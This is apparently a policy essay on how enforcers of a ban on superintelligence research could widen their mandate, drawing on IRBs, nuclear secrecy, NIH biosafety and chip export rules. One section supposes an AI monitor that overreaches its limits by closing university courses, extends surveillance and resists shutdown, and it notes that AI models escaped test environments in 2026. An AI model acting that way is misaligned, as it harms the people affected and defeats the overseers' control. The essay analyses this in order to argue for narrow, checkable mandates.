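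The enforcer should publish how many projects it cleared, reviewed and banned, how long its decisions took, how many appeals succeeded, and the results of its blind reviews and random audits. It should also publish short, anonymous accounts of gray-zone decisions, perhaps a year later, with enough detail for a researcher to compare a new project with an old one. If even an account like this would reveal a dangerous method, the enforcer can give it to an auditor with security clearance and publish the number of cases it has withheld.

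## Keeping the enforcer's mandate from widening

Suppose the enforcer bans a training method that saves 50 percent of the computation, on the ground that the saving is "dramatic". The next group's method saves 45 percent, which seems too close to treat differently. If each ruling lets reviewers ban a saving one-tenth smaller than the last, then ten rulings after the first, a 17 percent saving counts as dramatic, even though no single step looks unreasonable and nobody has amended the ban.

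This is *mandate creep*, the gradual extension of an enforcer's reach beyond what legislators meant it to cover. A legislature could also amend the ban to cover 17 percent savings. Researchers would face the same restriction, but people with the power to change the law would have chosen it on a known date, and voters could hold them responsible. Creep differs from authorized expansion in who makes the decision and how openly, and either can produce a sensible or a foolish rule.

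### Why enforcers reach further

Officials get more blame for misses than for wrongful bans. If an official clears an experiment that starts an outbreak, a legislative committee will ask who approved it, but nobody can identify the patients who might have benefited from a harmless experiment that the official blocked. If an official personally loses nothing from a wrongful ban, *F* in the error-cost formula is zero for that official, and so is the suspicion needed to justify a ban. This pressure may help explain why NIH's leaders wanted to suspend more tuberculosis projects in 2025 than their specialists did.

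Evasion also pushes the enforcer to widen its mandate. When a company designs something that falls just outside a ban, the enforcer looks foolish unless it widens the ban, and the wider ban may cover people who weren't evading anything.

Enforcers also start restricting earlier steps because it is easier to stop something early. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues bans superintelligence, then large training runs, then methods that would make smaller runs as powerful, then more efficient AI chips. Its notes suggest that research on consumer hardware might come next, if the hardware could train AI efficiently. Each step follows reasonably from the previous one. But designing graphics cards for video games is many steps away from building a superintelligence, and a reviewer can easily forget that.

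Finally, once an enforcement apparatus exists, other people find uses for it. In 2008 Poole Borough Council, in southern England, followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they really lived in a school's catchment area. It relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, a law better known for its use against terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. Tax inspectors, immigration officers and patent lawyers would be interested in an agency that could read every AI laboratory's code.

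### From medical experiments to oral history

American universities set up institutional review boards in the 1970s to protect people who take part in experiments, and a board can stop a study before it starts. According to *Digital ethnography*, the boards began to oversee the social sciences and humanities only in the 1990s, and still used a largely biomedical model. A historian who wanted to interview retired steelworkers might need approval from a committee used to reviewing drug trials.

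The federal definition of research made this possible because it covers systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a cautious board can find some of that in almost any scholarship. *Research approvals iceberg* summarizes the historian Zachary Schrag's account of what followed, in which social scientists had little say in rules that regulators derived mainly from medicine. The paper also describes a "low-key" study in England that needed approval from 89 professionals.

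In a 2005 report, research-integrity specialist C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues at the University of Illinois warned that "mission creep" was threatening academic freedom, according to a summary by the university's News Bureau, *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul*. In *Science* the following year, Gunsalus and colleagues blamed unclear definitions, a system that rewarded paperwork over difficult ethical questions, and exaggerated precautions against lawsuits and shutdowns. Boards had some reason to fear shutdowns, because federal officials had suspended nearly all federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins University in 2001 after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. Gunsalus and colleagues also thought the extra work distracted boards from risky studies, so a wider mandate could leave patients less safe.

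Historians won an exemption from review in 2003, but it proved unreliable. In September the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP 2003) agreed in a letter that oral history interviews generally did not need review. A month later, according to the Online Ethics Center, an OHRP official told the University of California, Los Angeles that the policy statement attached to the letter was not official guidance. The office reaffirmed the exclusion in January 2004. But the American Historical Association found only eleven university websites that discussed the agreement. A few boards stated that they alone could decide which interviews it excluded, so historians on those campuses had to apply to the board to learn whether they needed its review.

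In January 2017, sixteen federal agencies changed the definition of research. Schrag (2017), in *United States of America Frees Oral History*, called the change a great victory for freedom of speech. Under the revised rule, which took effect in January 2019 (Larson 2025, *Information about IRBs and Oral History*), scholarly and journalistic work focusing on specific individuals does not count as research. Draft guidance from HHS explains that a duty to minimize harm to the subject of a biography would be inappropriate, because the biographer may set out to show that the person does not deserve a good reputation. The exclusion depends on the activity, not the discipline. A medical report on one unusual patient can be excluded, while an ethnographer who interviews villagers to learn about their community still needs review.

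The boards' supporters are right that interviews can do serious harm. Former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland were promised confidentiality when they spoke to Boston College's Belfast Project, but from 2011 British authorities used American courts to obtain some of the recordings. A narrower mandate leaves such risks to historians' own codes of ethics. Still, a committee that screens medical experiments is not obviously the right body to prevent that harm.

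Old review practices have also continued since the rule changed. A historian interviewed in *Research Interviews in Historical Practice* says that an interview for a research project generally still "must be approved as exempt", though practice differs between departments. In IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill*, Schrag complains that the 2017 revision dropped an earlier proposal to make every institution offer an appeal. A research ban should, from the start, let researchers take disputes about the enforcer's jurisdiction to somebody other than the enforcer.

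### Nuclear ideas that are "born secret"

A founding text can also be so broad that the enforcer doesn't need to stretch it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, restricted "all data" about nuclear weapons. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction covers even the ideas of someone who has never seen a government document.

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published material and interviews, without access to classified documents. When *The Progressive* tried to print his article in 1979, the government argued that it still contained restricted data. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication that March. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to thermonuclear annihilation, while wrongly blocking it would infringe the right to publish. This reasoning is an example of the extreme-stakes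 problem, and it would justify suppressing a great many articles. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another writer with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

The government could go after Morland without misreading the law. Congress chose its wording when nearly all nuclear knowledge belonged to a government program, and by 1979 the same words covered a journalist's deductions. A ban on "all research relevant to superintelligence" would widen in the same way as more people learned to do such research. It would also give a judge very little basis for ruling that an enforcer had gone too far.

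### NIH's wider but lighter biosafety rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is openly trying to widen its biosafety mandate. Its guidelines, which date from the 1970s, cover recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids (genetic material that scientists have joined together or made). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, proposes replacing them with a policy on all "biohazards", which include natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins, prions, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. The policy would apply to laboratory work at any institution that takes NIH money, even on projects that somebody else pays for.

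Low-risk work would get easier, however. NIH's (2026) comparison of the two sets of rules shows that a university's biosafety committee could let one member approve certain projects on its behalf, such as research with well-characterized cell lines. The current guidelines don't allow this. The new rules wouldn't cover genetically modified plants, and universities would have to post reports of minor accidents on a public website instead of sending them to NIH.

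This is much closer to authorized expansion than to creep. NIH published the text before applying it and took comments until 19 October. But NIH wrote the old guidelines and will decide which objections to accept, and Congress does not have to vote. A legislature might reasonably tolerate this process for safety conditions attached to grants but not for a criminal ban.

The lighter treatment of low-risk projects answers the complaint about overloaded review boards well, but it may also make the enforcer's mandate easier to widen later. Once a laboratory has to register ordinary work with a committee, officials can tighten the requirements by moving that work into a stricter category, and few people outside the field will notice.

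### When a mandate is too rigid

A mandate that can't change has the opposite problem. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

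The bureau revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data exchange, so a score of 4,800 alone brought a chip under the rule. It also covered some lower-scoring chips with high performance per square millimeter, which stopped companies from escaping the limit by using more, smaller chips. The new rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400. In April 2025, officials told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

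Nvidia obeyed the 2022 rule as written. If officials had announced that 400 was close enough to 600, they would have stopped the A800 sooner, but exporters could no longer have relied on published numbers. Officials instead changed the text and explained why, and the chips remained legal to sell for a year. That delay may be tolerable for a trade rule, but it is long for a ban whose supporters fear missing even one prohibited project.

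A ban on training methods would invite the same tactic. If "dramatic" officially meant a saving of at least 50 percent, a developer could publish two methods that each saved 49 percent. If the savings combined fully, anyone using both would need only 26 percent of the original computation (0.51 × 0.51). The enforcer would need a lawful way to treat the two methods as one.

### The power to redefine restricted research

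Scher and colleagues try to solve this by letting the treaty's enforcer adapt the restrictions. Under Article VIII, the research division may "modify the definition of Restricted Research and its categories" when conditions change, or when a government, an organization or a researcher asks. The division may also move the boundary between Controlled and Banned research.

Such a power makes sense because a new approach to AI might need far less computing than today's, and treaty amendments tend to be slow. Scher and colleagues want the power to cover work in other fields if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence, and one of their examples is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. But connectomics is also a branch of neuroscience, and a scientist studying epilepsy might not expect an AI treaty to cover their work.

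The draft does limit the power. Restrictions must stay within Article VIII's stated purpose, and a fundamental change to that purpose requires a formal amendment. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions.

These limits are weaker than they look, partly because the procedure is unclear. Article VIII requires changes to follow the process in Article III. But Article VIII is missing from Article III's list of articles whose technical definitions the body may propose to change, and from a similar list in the article on amendments. This may be a drafting slip. The only explicit procedure is for urgent changes, which lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. An ordinary change might stand unless somebody vetoes it. If so, an emergency measure would need more support to survive than a routine one,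 and a ban on a new field would last indefinitely if Washington and Beijing did nothing.

Other countries could send recommendations to the council but could not block a change. Even a formal amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed. Scher and colleagues warn that unchecked "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions. They propose careful review by the council, whose members would also run the inspections.

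The thirty-day power is worth keeping, but the same restriction should not be renewable when it lapses. Any permanent addition should need the council's positive approval and a public explanation of how the research would lead to superintelligence or defeat verification. The drawback is that a dispute between the United States and China could block approval and reopen a dangerous field after a month. A longer emergency period, perhaps ninety days, would lower that risk but make researchers doing harmless work wait longer.

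### An AI enforcer that maximizes its goal

An AI monitor could widen its own mandate if people phrase its task too broadly. A monitor told to "minimize the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence" can never finish, because that chance also depends on chip factories, university courses, electricity supplies and whether voters elect someone who wants to repeal the ban. The similar-sounding instruction "do not approve a project that the ban covers" gives the monitor a task it can finish by dealing with the projects it receives.

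Suppose a monitor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will build a superintelligence next year, and calculates that closing every university course in machine learning would lower it to 0.9 in 1,000. If its instruction is only to enforce the ban, it should leave the courses alone. But if its instruction is to minimize the chance of a superintelligence, it should try to close them, because that instruction gives no weight to the students. It should then look for the next reduction. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since its absence would make a superintelligence slightly more likely.

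A target does not solve this. A monitor told to keep the chance below 1 in 10,000 will always have some uncertainty in its estimate, and it can usually reduce that uncertainty a little by watching more people. Adding penalties for closing courses or resisting shutdown would help only with the harms someone thought to list.

The narrower instruction also has a weakness if it uses the word "permit". A guard permits a theft by unlocking the door, but we might also say that he permits any theft he could have prevented. The draft treaty's first article uses the word too, but it addresses governments, which are restrained by courts and budgets. In an AI system's instructions, a broad reading of "permit" comes close to "minimize". In an experiment by He and colleagues, five models tended to read a rule about existential risk broadly, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

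People can reduce the danger by limiting the monitor's powers as well as its goals. An overzealous monitor that can only clear projects, flag them and impose short pauses will flag and pause too much, but it will have no authority over a university's courses. This works only if the monitor can't get around its limits. AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026, so an enforcer should not assume that written limits are enough.

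Some writers have considered giving an AI the larger task on purpose. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a "global AI nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide powers of surveillance, to delay more advanced AI until people understood it better. He proposed that the nanny have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing things that most people would oppose if they knew in advance, and that it give up control within 200 years. But it would also have a mandate to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. Those might include strong encryption or a computer that the nanny couldn't inspect. People would also have to get the nanny's goals right before switching it on, which is close to the problem the delay was meant to give them time to solve.

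In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why anyone might accept so much control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be a technology that destroys civilization by default. If a few people could easily devastate cities, deterrence would not stop all of them, so governments would have to catch them before they acted. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this prevention, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI looks for suspicious activity. He does not simply recommend it, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant.

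Critics give that danger more weight. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely and would itself be a global catastrophe, so a remedy that makes such a government more likely may not reduce the total risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), object to letting a small, unrepresentative field of scholars define such dangers for everyone else.

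Much depends on how little compute a superintelligence ends up requiring. If efficiency kept tripling each year, the smallest cluster inspectors need to monitor would shrink from sixteen H100 chips to less than one after three years (16/27, or about 0.6). At the slower rate implied by Patel and Han's experiments, this would take five years. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that once merely running a model is dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that can run one.

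Supporters of a research ban have a good reply to people who worry that the enforcer's mandate will widen. Restricting a few kinds of research now might save a later government from having to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues call "certainly not morally desirable". The reply is weaker if a ban only delays those inspections by a few years. In either case, it does not justify letting an AI enforcer extend its own surveillance as its estimates change. A legislature should decide how much privacy to give up for how much safety, and it may decide to accept more risk.

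### What each safeguard costs

The basic protection is to let the enforcer apply the ban but **allow only a separate body to amend it**. The main drawback is delay. The export bureau took a year to deal with the A800 even though it could change its own rule, and a legislature might take longer. Temporary emergency powers can cover part of that delay.

An **expiry date** forces somebody to reconsider the ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. MIRI's draft also has no end date, though it provides for a review conference every three years. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but AI developers might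 spend the last months preparing to race, and they would lobby governments not to renew. It seems better to keep the core ban in force and give expiry dates only to later additions. If reviewers added connectomics to the ban, for example, that addition could lapse after two years unless the council readopted it. Restrictions on dangerous research might then lapse through neglect, however.

Renewal can also become a formality. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government demand business records in terrorism investigations, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it until 2020.

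That law also shows the value of **narrow construction**, which means choosing the narrower plausible reading when a text is unclear. The law let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted that this covered records of most Americans' phone calls, because investigators might later find something useful among them. In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had not authorized anything so broad. The drawback of narrow construction is that until legislators amend the text, some projects they would have wanted to stop will go ahead. It is most useful for vague words such as "relevant" and "materially", which can otherwise be read to cover almost anything.

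**Limits on the use of data** make the apparatus less attractive to other agencies. Scher suggests that AI code review could report only findings about compliance, and that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The draft treaty has weaker limits. It requires inspectors to pass on only pertinent information, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, which could include interviews with researchers and details of other countries' training runs.

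Under a strict limit on its mandate, a monitor that came across a reckless pathogen experiment could not report it. A narrow exception for immediate danger to life would let the monitor alert the responsible agency. Each further exception, such as one for fraud or immigration offenses, would make the monitor more like a general police force.

An enforcer should also **confine its remedies to the banned act**. It could stop the hospital group from publishing its training method without closing the group or barring its members from other work. The draft treaty applies this principle to military attacks on AI facilities, which must be necessary and proportionate, must not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government, and must end when the threat does. The attacking country must also state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The draft requires no such statement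 when the research division redefines what scientists may study. Confined remedies need more supervision than closing a laboratory, and they deter less. The American pathogen policy imposes broader penalties, with funding exclusions of up to five years.

Outsiders can use published reasons to detect a widening mandate if they can compare decisions over time. An enforcer could choose 100 varied projects when the ban begins, record how it classifies each one, and have a fresh panel classify them again every year without seeing the earlier answers. Suppose reviewers ban 10 of them in the first year and 25 in the fifth under the same law. Some of the increase might reflect new evidence about what the methods can do, so the panel should use the original facts. Any large increase that remains probably means the mandate has widened. The exercise would take reviewers perhaps a few weeks a year, and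 the enforcer would have to keep some of the dangerous examples secret.

Finally, **courts can refuse to defer to the enforcer**. For forty years, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries agency that made herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry, although the statute did not clearly allow this. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's views. If Congress banned methods that "dramatically" reduce computation, a judge would not have to accept an agency's claim that a 17 percent reduction was dramatic.

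Litigation is slow, and judges know less about training methods than the agency does. Courts may also disagree until a higher court settles the question. The ruling would help little with the July 2026 pathogen policy, which is the government's own document and not a statute. It would not help researchers under the draft treaty's procedures either, because only governments can raise disputes and the Executive Council decides them.

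Congress can also give much of the power back to agencies. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may expressly let an agency define a term, and judges then mainly check that the agency acted reasonably and within the limits Congress set. An American law with a clause like Article VIII's could therefore leave the definition of restricted research largely to its enforcer. If legislators want judges to keep the enforcer within the ban's limits, they will have to define the important terms themselves and revisit them when training methods change.
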